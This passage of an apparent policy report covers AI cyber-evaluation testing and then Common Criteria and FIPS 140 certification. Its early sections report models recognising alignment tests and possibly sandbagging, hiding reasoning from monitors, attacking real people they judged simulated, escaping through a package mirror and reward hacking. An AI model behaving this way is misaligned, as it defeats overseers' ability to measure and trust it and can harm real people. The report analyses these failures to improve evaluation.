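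GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But AISI had misconfigured the network's router, so an agent could disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models in effect started with a foothold in the network.

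The error weakens the claim that the newer models can break into such a network from outside. AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber capability. One criterion for that rating is an end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The agents did much of that attack, but they could skip what should have been its first stage. Even so, the test was not easy, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show, and the gap between the models is too large to dismiss. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

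AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The router error remained after this work, since reviewing a design doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake in the finished network's settings.

### Models that recognise the test

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores low to avoid some consequence. In a test of conduct, the worry is that the model behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

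Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third test. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may not be inclined to sandbag, or it may have recognised the test and given the answers its testers wanted.

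Newer models suspect tests more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, examining the model's internal activity and counting only cases where awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice. This was true of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

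cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. This is a fair criticism, because without both, nobody can correct a result for the effect. These figures come from tests of conduct, however, and are not evidence that Mythos 5.2 hides its hacking ability.

Evaluators often check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any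 working. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in a simulated environment. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

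Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. That seems right, since the same belief did not stop Mythos 5 from acting against real people in July. But their conclusion covers only harmful behaviour, and good behaviour is still hard to interpret when the model suspects a test.

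### Realism against containment

A more realistic test can be more accurate, but it often gives the agent more ways to cause harm. Internet access is the clearest case. Zero Energy had none, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access, meant to match a real attacker's, was standard in AISI's cyber tests until the incident. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work under tighter controls.

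Removing internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack. The effect on accuracy depends on what the test is meant to measure. A real attacker can look up a newly published flaw, download a tool, rent a server or send a deceptive email to an employee. An agent in a sealed network can do none of these things, so its score may understate the danger. But it also can't look up a walkthrough of the challenge, so a sealed test may measure general hacking skill more accurately than an open one.

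A closed network may also change how agents work. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier tests. The models' greater ability is probably the main cause. But an agent that can't download a tool has more reason to build one, so the closed network may have prompted some of this behaviour.

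Other compromises in Zero Energy made the attack easier than it would be on many real networks. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, so the results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which helps protect password hashes from theft. Since the goal was to recover a password hash, turning these protections off may have made the attack easier. The small network also had no cloud systems or real users, which removed some complications for an attacker but also some possible ways in.

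Evaluators can compromise by providing a fixed collection of tools, copies of useful websites or access to a short list of approved addresses. Each makes the test more realistic, but a model can escape through any service that connects to the outside, as happened with OpenAI's package mirror. A fixed collection with no outside connection is safer, but it goes out of date, and whoever builds it has to guess what an attacker would need.

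Evaluators could estimate how much removing internet access lowers scores by running a less dangerous model with and without it and comparing the results. The estimate would be rough, because a stronger model might use the internet in ways that a weaker one could not.

### What a security certificate would miss

A laboratory checking only for containment would have had little reason to fail Zero Energy for its router error. The error affected traffic inside a simulated network with no internet connection, and put nobody outside at risk. A broken task, a lenient grader or a small token budget also puts nobody outside at risk. Finding these faults takes people who understand the capability under test, and a laboratory accredited for security work may not employ any.

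Evaluators can find some faults before a test begins. They can confirm that each task works by solving it themselves or running a known solution. They can submit an empty answer to see whether the grader accepts it, then try to fool the grader. The International Network recommends inspecting tasks by hand where possible and comparing a sample of automated grades with human judgements. If evaluators adjust the test as they go, they should record each change and its effect on the results.

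The Network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated testing of language models that NIST published as a draft in early 2026. Like NIST, the Network asks evaluators to design tests that allow fair comparisons, reflect real conditions as far as practical and keep costs under control. It also adopts NIST's concern with elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". The advice is therefore broader than the 2025 audit, which mainly dealt with faults in tasks and graders. But the Network's document does not cover tests of agents, and it refers evaluators to NIST, METR, and Zhu and colleagues on matters such as sandbox configuration. An evaluator running a test like Zero Energy therefore has to combine advice from several sources, and following it does not lead to a certificate.

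Other faults appear only when a particular model takes the test. Human review of GPT-5.4's runs showed METR how much reward hacking had inflated the model's score. Models also differ in whether they recognize a test and whether they refuse tasks. An environment may give valid scores for one model but invalid scores for its successor if the successor finds a shortcut that earlier models missed. Even if a certificate covered measurement, someone would still have to check the results each time a model is tested.

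A certificate that covered only security would not address wrong measurements. It could even make matters worse if readers assumed that a certified environment gives reliable scores.

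## How Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certification work

Governments set up both schemes to have someone other than the seller check the security products they were buying. Common Criteria covers almost any information technology product, and the vendor usually chooses which security claims a laboratory will check. FIPS 140 covers only cryptographic modules, which are the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage keys. The US government sets the requirements for FIPS 140.

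### From the Orange Book to Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It sorted computer systems into seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. Each class combined a set of security features with a degree of checking, so a vendor that wanted more thorough checking also had to build more features. The features suited military computers that had to keep secrets from users without the right clearance, but were a poor fit for firewalls, databases and most commercial products.

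France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own criteria, ITSEC, in 1991. ITSEC graded how thoroughly a product was checked separately from its features, so a vendor could have a simple product checked very thoroughly. Canada wrote a third set of criteria. A vendor selling in several countries could then face several examinations of the same product, and the governments agreed to merge their criteria. The first version of Common Criteria came out in 1996 and kept ITSEC's separation between features and thoroughness of checking.

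The current version is CC:2022, according to Common Criteria's *Publications* page, and laboratories have had to use it for new product evaluations since mid-2024. They must also apply 263 pages of corrections. The CCUF (2026), a forum for users of the scheme, complained in March that the corrections made the new version hard to apply, and asked for a revised edition as soon as possible. The standards body ISO (2026), which publishes the same criteria as an international standard, released one in May.

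### One product from security target to certificate

Kyocera's TASKalfa MZ10500ci and MZ9500ci are multifunction office printers. Combitech's *Current certifications* lists Kyocera as both their developer and the "sponsor", the party that requests and pays for the evaluation. Combitech, a Swedish company, is the testing laboratory.

A vendor begins with a security target, a document that states what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. A printer company might claim that its machine erases stored copies of documents and releases a print job only to the person who sent it, assuming that outsiders can't enter the office where the machine stands. The security target expresses these claims as requirements, mostly from a standard catalogue, and names the assurance level the vendor wants. The vendor can choose the requirements itself or adopt a protection profile, a shared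 set for one class of product, as Kyocera did.

The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate will cover. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", and the laboratory accepts the vendor's assumptions about it. These assumptions can exclude whole classes of attack from the evaluation. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the methodology that laboratories follow, restricting physical access to authorised users may be enough to rule out tampering. A buyer who puts a printer certified on that assumption in a public lobby loses that protection, and the laboratory may never have checked what happens without it. Vendors also have a reason to define the target narrowly, because a laboratory can't find fault with parts it doesn't examine.

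The laboratory reviews the security target first, then the product's design documents, manuals and development practices. It then tests the product and looks for ways to attack it. When it finds a problem, the vendor can change the product or the documents and resubmit them, so a problem does not usually mean failure.

The laboratory reports to a certification body, traditionally a government agency. This body supervises the work, reviews the laboratory's reasoning and decides whether to issue the certificate. In the EU's version of the scheme, *Documents*, published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, includes the certificate, a report and the security target for individual products. A careful buyer needs the security target most, because it contains the claims and assumptions.

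The certificate covers only the version examined. A vendor can ask the certification body to extend it to a minor update, but a major change requires another product evaluation. Under a rule that took effect in 2019, announced in Common Criteria's *News and Events*, certificates stay on the international list for five years and then move to an archive.

### What the seven levels add

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, or EALs. Each level includes the checks of the level below or stricter versions of them. The last column shows the strength of attacker the product must withstand, on a scale explained below.

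| Level | Official name | Main additions | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests, a check of the manuals and a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's design information and test results; a vulnerability analysis; secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; security controls where the product is developed | Basic |
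| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design and access to source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | Design descriptions in a precisely defined notation; well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies; a simpler, layered design | High |
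| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and high-level design; the laboratory confirms all of the developer's test results | High |

A laboratory can complete an EAL1 examination without the developer's help, but needs the developer's cooperation from EAL2 upwards. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product, because higher levels affect how developers write the product. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that can be analysed mathematically. An entire evaluation environment, with its harness, package mirror and hundreds of tasks, would be a very unlikely candidate for EAL7.

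EAL1, EAL2 and EAL3 require the product to withstand only a Basic attacker, and EAL6 and EAL7 both require it to withstand a High one. Moving from EAL1 to EAL3 or from EAL6 to EAL7 therefore adds checks but doesn't raise the required resistance. The required resistance rises with each step from EAL3 to EAL6, but only for the functions the vendor has claimed and under the assumptions it has made.

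Kyocera's printers appear twice on Combitech's list, once at EAL2 and once at EAL1. The two entries name different protection profiles, which require different checks, so the higher level does not mean that the same printers are safer under one certificate than under the other.

A vendor can also add individual requirements to a level, which Common Criteria calls augmentation. Both Kyocera entries add ALC_FLR.2, which covers how a developer receives reports of security flaws and corrects them. A vendor cannot remove requirements, so it cannot claim EAL4 while omitting the source code requirement.

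### Protection profiles and their tests

Protection profiles set common requirements for a class of product, because buyers would struggle to compare two certified firewalls if every vendor wrote its own claims. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* guidance recommends that system architects match their needs to existing profiles, though it treats certification as only one part of assessing a product's risks.

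International technical communities write many of these profiles. The groups that CCUF lists work on products such as databases, disk encryption, biometric systems, printers and network equipment, but none covers AI testing environments. CCUF lists AI among possible subjects for new communities, and ISO has projects on examining AI functions and on applying attack potential to deep learning. Judging by their titles, the ISO projects are about products that contain AI, and would not directly help with a sandbox where the attacker is the model being tested inside it.

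A profile can also specify how a laboratory should test each requirement. Part 4 of Common Criteria (2022) sets out how to write such instructions, including the skills and tools the laboratory needs and what counts as a pass. The instructions are meant to help different laboratories reach the same result. A certification body can reject a profile's tests and then decline product evaluations that depend on them.

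The strictest kind of profile requires "exact conformance", which prevents a vendor from adding claims of its own. The US scheme accepts only products that conform exactly to a profile it has approved, so vendors no longer choose the assurance level for an American certificate. Exact conformance makes products easier to compare, but someone has to write a profile before a new kind of product can enter the scheme.

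Common Criteria also has two procedures that would suit AI testing better than a certificate for a single product. The first is a separate set of assurance packages for combinations of parts that laboratories have already examined individually, because two sound parts can still interact badly. The second, described in a supporting document, is site certification, which lets a laboratory reuse its findings about a development site for several products. An AI testing organisation could similarly have its premises, staff controls and log storage examined once and rely on the findings for many tests, although each environment would still need its own examination.

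### How a laboratory looks for weaknesses

Common Criteria grades the search for vulnerabilities on its own scale, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At AVA_VAN.1, the laboratory mainly searches public sources for known flaws. At AVA_VAN.2, it also analyses the design, using its experience of similar products. At AVA_VAN.3, it concentrates on areas that caused concern during the rest of the examination. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, it must examine all the evidence using a planned method, and it should reach agreement with the certification body on that method.

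For example, the laboratory might ask whether malformed input could crash an interface or a memory error could break the separation between two processes. It also considers misuse, including whether someone could accidentally put the product into an insecure state and whether anyone would notice. The laboratory then tries attacks based on the plausible weaknesses. It must document each test in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it.

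At AVA_VAN.4, the laboratory doesn't have to test for attacks beyond the ability of a Moderate attacker. If it finds one anyway, it records a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass. A certified product may therefore have known weaknesses that the laboratory judged too difficult for a Moderate attacker to exploit.

### How attack potential is scored

The laboratory measures an attack's difficulty by adding points for five factors.

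| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13) and 2 more for each extra month up to six (17); longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
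| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means that the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. "Easy" access means less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it. "Specialised" equipment includes hundreds of linked PCs or an extensive attack program the attacker has to write.

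The total places the attack in a band. The result depends on the easiest successful attack the laboratory finds, however well the product resists the others.

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest vulnerability grade the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2, used in EAL2 and EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3, used in EAL4 |
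| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4, used in EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5, used in EAL6 and EAL7 |

The methodology includes a worked example in which a person at an unguarded terminal guesses another user's pass number. The number must have four to six digits, with no repeated digits or runs such as 3456. In the worst case, the user picks four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count after five minutes. The attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

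The attacker is a layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, each of which scores 0. Taking more than a day but less than a week scores 1. The methodology gives the total as 1, even though it describes the access as "easy", which should add another point. Strictly, 42 hours of access is too long to count as easy, and moderate access would bring the total to 5. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) did not correct this. The product fails at every level with any of these totals, because all of them are below 10, but a few points could decide whether a product near a boundary passes.

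A harder attack might take an expert (6 points) three weeks (4), with restricted documents (3), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 21, so the product could meet AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5. If someone later published a tool that let a layman carry out the same attack in a day, and the other factors stayed the same, the score would drop to 11 and the same product would meet only AVA_VAN.2.

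According to the methodology, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies, and several weaknesses can be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest. The methodology assigns no separate points for motivation, although a motivated attacker may acquire more expertise and better equipment.

Smart cards have their own scale, which scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists 31 points as the threshold for resisting High attackers, compared with 25 under the general method. A card whose easiest successful attack scores 25 resists only Moderate attackers. Scores for different technologies therefore can't be compared directly, and a scheme for AI testing would probably need its own scale.

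### Mutual recognition and the EU scheme

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept certificates issued in other member countries, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the certification for each market. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, but only about half issue certificates, and the rest just accept them.

Since a revision in 2014, members have had to recognise certificates only up to EAL2 plus procedures for fixing flaws. Certificates based on an internationally agreed protection profile, however, can include requirements up to EAL4. Kyocera's certificate, at EAL2 with flaw-reporting procedures, is at the general limit. A country can accept a higher certificate, but one issued at EAL5 normally counts abroad only as EAL2.

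Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that examining individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, which also depends on the design of the wider system, awareness of threats and speed of response. It also cited limited demand from vendors. Britain still sees some value in the certificates, since it recognises those issued by other members. But the first reason applies strongly to AI testing, where the failures at OpenAI involved how several components worked together and how slowly staff responded.

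The EU adopted its own version of Common Criteria, EUCC, through Implementing Regulation 2024/482. EUCC has applied since February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes. It uses the same criteria and laboratory methods but has only two levels, based on the vulnerability analysis rather than the EAL. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. This emphasizes the attacks a product can resist, though the result still applies only to the claims in its security target.

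An accredited private body can issue a certificate at the substantial level. At the high level, a national authority has to issue the certificate itself or authorise another body to do so. Vendors cannot certify their own products at either level.

EUCC normally reserves AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 for smart cards, hardware in protective enclosures and products covered by certain approved profiles. The smart-card and hardware industries have detailed shared methods for scoring attacks, such as ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). A software sandbox would normally be limited to AVA_VAN.3 unless the EU approved a suitable profile, so a certifier would usually check it only against Enhanced-Basic attackers. That is a low standard for software meant to hold some of the most capable hacking agents.

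EUCC also requires vendors to watch for new vulnerabilities after certification, assess their effect on the certified product and report serious ones to the certification body. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor doesn't deal with the problem.

### FIPS 140-3: the module and its boundary

FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use modules that have passed FIPS 140. NIST runs the certification programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and calls certification "validation". The current standard, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019 and takes most of its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

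The vendor defines a cryptographic boundary around the hardware, software and firmware that make up the module, which might be a single chip, a complete network device or a software library. OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption, keeps its validated algorithms in a separate component called the FIPS provider, and only that component is inside the boundary. A web server that uses the FIPS provider can still have a serious flaw elsewhere or call an algorithm outside the boundary.

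NIST needs evidence that the algorithms work before it can validate the module. A NIST server sends inputs to a test system, which runs them through the vendor's code and returns the answers. The server then automatically compares these with the correct answers. This works because an encryption algorithm has one right output for each input and key. Most of an AI evaluation environment can't be tested this way, but some graders could be, using submissions known to be right or wrong.

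An accredited laboratory hired by the vendor then tests the whole module in eleven areas, including its interfaces, key handling, physical protection and self-tests. The module receives a security level from 1 to 4. NIST's accreditation programme assesses the laboratories' competence.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and self-tests, with no special physical protection |
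| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; users authenticate at least by role |
| 3 | Strong enclosures that erase keys when someone opens a cover; users authenticate as individuals |
| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; authentication by more than one method |

Unlike an EAL, a FIPS level indicates how much protection the module offers, because NIST sets the required security features as well as the tests. The overall level is the lowest the module achieves in any area that applies to it, so strong encryption can't compensate for weak physical protection. A software-only module running on an ordinary operating system can't be rated above Level 2.

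The laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, who question the laboratory and the vendor before deciding. Vendors may wait many months for this review. The certificate names the module's version and level and, for software, the platforms on which the laboratory tested it. A public document called the security policy explains how to run the module in its approved mode.

Under FIPS 140, laboratories check whether the module meets a fixed list of requirements. This makes results more consistent, but laboratories can easily miss a flaw that the list doesn't cover. FIPS 140 has no equivalent of Common Criteria's attack-potential score or its broad search for new weaknesses. A Common Criteria laboratory might have looked for a problem like the previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package mirror, while a laboratory following a FIPS-style checklist would probably have missed it.

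A standard certificate lasts five years. The module then moves to a historical list. Agencies can keep using it in existing systems if they accept the risk, but they should not buy it for new ones. NIST can act sooner if it withdraws approval from an algorithm or finds that the module doesn't comply. It had scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to the historical list in September 2026.

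### The two schemes side by side

| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What is certified | A product in a stated version and configuration, against the claims in its security target | A cryptographic module inside a stated boundary |
| Who sets the requirements | The vendor, or the authors of a protection profile | NIST, mostly through an international standard |
| What the level means | How thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims | How much protection the module provides |
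| Who pays | The vendor or another sponsor | The vendor, including a fee to NIST |
| Who tests | An accredited or licensed laboratory | A laboratory accredited by NIST |
| Who decides | A national certification body; in the EU, sometimes a private one | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| What ends a certificate | Expiry, normally after five years, or withdrawal | Expiry, normally after five years, withdrawal or a change in approved algorithms |

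In both schemes, an operator who changes a certified product can lose the benefit of the certificate long before it expires. If OpenAI's environment had held either certificate, the hurried repairs to its package mirror in early July could have left the environment running a configuration that the certificate didn't cover. Waiting for approval of the repairs would have kept the certificate valid, but OpenAI would have had to stop the tests or leave a known vulnerability open.

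## What certification costs and how long it takes

Certification under either Common Criteria or FIPS 140 typically takes about a year. A Common Criteria evaluation has cost from $100,000 to $750,000, depending mainly on the level. Most public figures by level are about twenty years old, but NIST's lists show the current status of FIPS 140 modules.

### Common Criteria costs by level

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US Common Criteria scheme. In 2004 its director, Jean Schaffer, passed on the testing laboratories' figures for EAL2 and EAL4. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, quoted them on a blog. *GAO*, a 2006 FCW news story, includes an estimate from Cisco, the network equipment maker. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) gives a figure for a typical case.

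| Level | Year | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable to EAL4 | Mid to late 1990s | $1 million to $2.5 million | Not given | Vendors |
| EAL2 | 2004 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | NIAP's director, in Shostack |
| EAL4 | 2004 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | NIAP's director, in Shostack |
| Not given | 2006 | Not given | 10–18 months | Cisco, in FCW |
| Typical case | 2007 | $250,000 | 2 years | Jackson |

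US consumer prices have risen by roughly three-quarters since 2004. If laboratory fees had risen at the same rate, EAL2 would now cost about $175,000 to $300,000 and EAL4 about $525,000 to $1.3 million. These figures are rough, and vendors can no longer choose a level under the US scheme.

The durations differ partly because vendors and laboratories measure different periods. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, while laboratories count from signing the contract to finishing the tests. Before the contract is signed, a vendor has to choose a laboratory and write the documents it will examine, which took about six months on average. Adding that to NIAP's EAL2 figure of four to six months gives 10 to 12 months, near the lower end of Cisco's range. The head of a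 testing laboratory told FCW that testing could take as little as two to four weeks.

GAO's figures give a separate estimate of how long evaluation takes. In February 2006 the US scheme had 142 products in evaluation, and five to seven more were entering each month. If the number in evaluation had been steady, products would have stayed an average of 20 to 28 months (142 divided by the monthly intake). The number was rising, so the estimate is approximate, but it is closer to Jackson's two years than to the laboratories' figures for EAL2.

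Some products took much longer. NIAP's January 2009 list, *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, still included a Boeing network server that appears to have entered evaluation for EAL7 in October 2005 and a network encryption product that appears to have entered evaluation for EAL4 in May 2006.

Laboratory fees also leave out what the vendor spends on changing its product. According to Jackson, aiming for EAL4 instead of EAL2 could double development time. GAO found that vendors could lower the cost by dropping claims that agencies didn't need, which they often included even though each claim added work. It also found that examining a product cost less if a small number of components handled its security functions.

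### Old products and too few reviewers

By the time a product had its certificate, the vendor had often released a newer version. GAO surveyed federal agencies and found that 10 of the 18 that had bought certified products had trouble because the listed versions were not the latest. Seven said products they needed were not on the list.

Vendors made the same complaint. Wesley Higaki, who managed certification at the security company Symantec, said in *Symantec*, a 2007 GCN interview, that commercial software might have a shelf life of only a year or so. An examination could take up to a year, and it could not start until development was well advanced because the security target has to describe the finished product. A product could be close to retirement by the time it was certified.

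Part of the delay came from a shortage of government reviewers. NIAP lost about ten of them in the 2005 fiscal year, and GAO reported that a replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training. Many reviewers were near retirement, and the job did not attract recent graduates. In October 2007 NIAP began accepting new products only if they were for national security customers and either followed a US government protection profile or aimed for EAL4 or above. Even these had to wait until a reviewer was free. An AI scheme would probably find it harder to recruit reviewers, because AI developers would want to hire the same people.

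Critics also doubted that the results were worth the money. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that a $10,000 process lasting a few weeks would be acceptable, but that a vendor facing a bill in the millions should spend the money improving the product. Shostack pointed out that $100,000 could instead pay an expert to review a product's security for three to six months.

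NIAP officials told GAO that an examination led to two or three fixes on average. At the 2004 price for EAL2, that is about $33,000 to $85,000 per fix. But the fixes could be anything from trivial to serious, and NIAP had not collected the laboratories' findings, which were covered by confidentiality agreements. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented, so the scheme's critics and defenders both lacked the most useful evidence.

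The cost is easier to justify when many buyers share the result. NIAP (2023) argues in a brochure that certification lets agencies buy commercial products without each paying and waiting for its own tests. International recognition adds to this saving.

### The FIPS 140-3 queue

FIPS 140 has fewer published prices. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing company Lightship Security, warns that laboratory fees can be significant. NIST also charges a fee before it begins a review. Waiting times are much better documented, and most of the wait has come after the laboratory finished its work.

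NIST began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022. By the spring of 2024, only 19 had completed the process, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors with certification. Corsec reported that the government stage took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days by May 2024. The wait for modules under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, stayed close to 400 days.

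By 24 September 2025 the programme had 236 modules in process and about 15 staff, according to Lawlor. It had issued seven validations in August and September. A typical Level 1 module took about a year, of which testing took only two to four months.

Vendors also faced a deadline in September 2026, when FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to the historical list. A vendor without a FIPS 140-3 certificate by then could lose federal sales. Both of NIST's lists from November 2026 contain only FIPS 140-3 modules.

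The queue had shrunk by then. NIST's list of 24 November has 182 modules in process and gives details of 174:

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Under review | 72 |
| Laboratory answering reviewers' comments | 50 |
| Government reviewers considering the answers | 20 |
| Awaiting a resubmitted report | 15 |
| Awaiting review | 12 |
| Final steps | 3 |
| Awaiting payment of NIST's fee | 2 |

Eight of the 12 modules awaiting review had been at that stage for less than a month. The other four, all storage devices from SK hynix, had been there since 2025. Unpaid fees might explain those four, since a review can't start until the laboratory pays. The module that had been under review longest entered that stage on 30 July. Vendors now seem to wait weeks for a review to begin, down from a year or more.

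### Why one month's figures can mislead

Dividing the number of modules in process by the number that leave each month gives a simple estimate of the wait. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process and seven had been validated in two months, or 3.5 a month. At that rate, the wait would be 67 months, or more than five and a half years.

That estimate was far too high. At 3.5 validations a month, only 49 modules would have left the list over the next 14 months, but the list shrank by 54 even though laboratories kept submitting new modules. Unless vendors withdrew many modules, the programme must have issued validations much faster than it did in August and September 2025.

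The formula gives a reliable average only when modules arrive and leave at a steady rate over a long period. An estimate based on two slow months can be several times too long, and one based on a burst of approvals can be too short. For the 182 modules now in process, the estimate is 52 months at the old rate, 12 months at 15 validations a month, or six months at 30.

In November 2026, 50 of the listed modules were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, and hiring more government reviewers would not have helped them directly. NIST's dates on the lists show when a module entered its current stage, so a module that has just changed stages looks like a new arrival. The July date for the oldest review therefore doesn't mean that every module will finish within four months.

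NIST also lists 226 modules that were still at testing laboratories on 28 November, some of them since March 2024. One, added in April 2025, is a Microsoft encryption library for a 2023 version of Windows 11. The list is a poor measure of the government's speed, because NIST publishes it as a marketing service for vendors and doesn't know when the laboratories will submit their reports.

### How a security fix can end a certificate

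A certificate covers only one version of a product, so fixing a flaw can leave the new version uncertified. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier write in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* that the vendor can either release the fix and lose the certificate or keep selling the vulnerable version as certified.

Buyers face a similar choice if their rules require certified products. Higaki told GCN about government customers who installed the certified version of a product and upgraded it a few minutes later. They ended up with safer software, but the certificate no longer covered it.

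Common Criteria's main remedy is certificate maintenance, in which the vendor submits only the changes for examination. NIAP's director told Route Fifty in 2007 that this had made "some headway" against what she called a huge problem. But Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22% of products with valid certificates were under maintenance, and about 15% excluding chips and smart cards. Smart-card makers may find maintenance more worthwhile because their customers often insist on a certificate. Most software vendors evidently let the certificate lapse in practice or paid for a new examination later.

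FIPS 140 also has procedures for updating a validated module, including one for fixing published vulnerabilities. Lawlor advises vendors to plan for such fixes throughout the certificate's five-year life. But by autumn 2025, vendors could no longer submit updates for modules certified under FIPS 140-2. A vendor that found a flaw during roughly the last year of those certificates could not get the repaired module certified under the old standard.

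### Attempts to speed up FIPS 140

In February 2024 the programme proposed provisional validation, later renamed interim validation, for modules submitted before that year. According to Corsec, the programme at first wanted at least 95% of the modules to switch to a new report format, although no module had yet earned a certificate using it. It had dropped that requirement by May, after vendors and laboratories objected.

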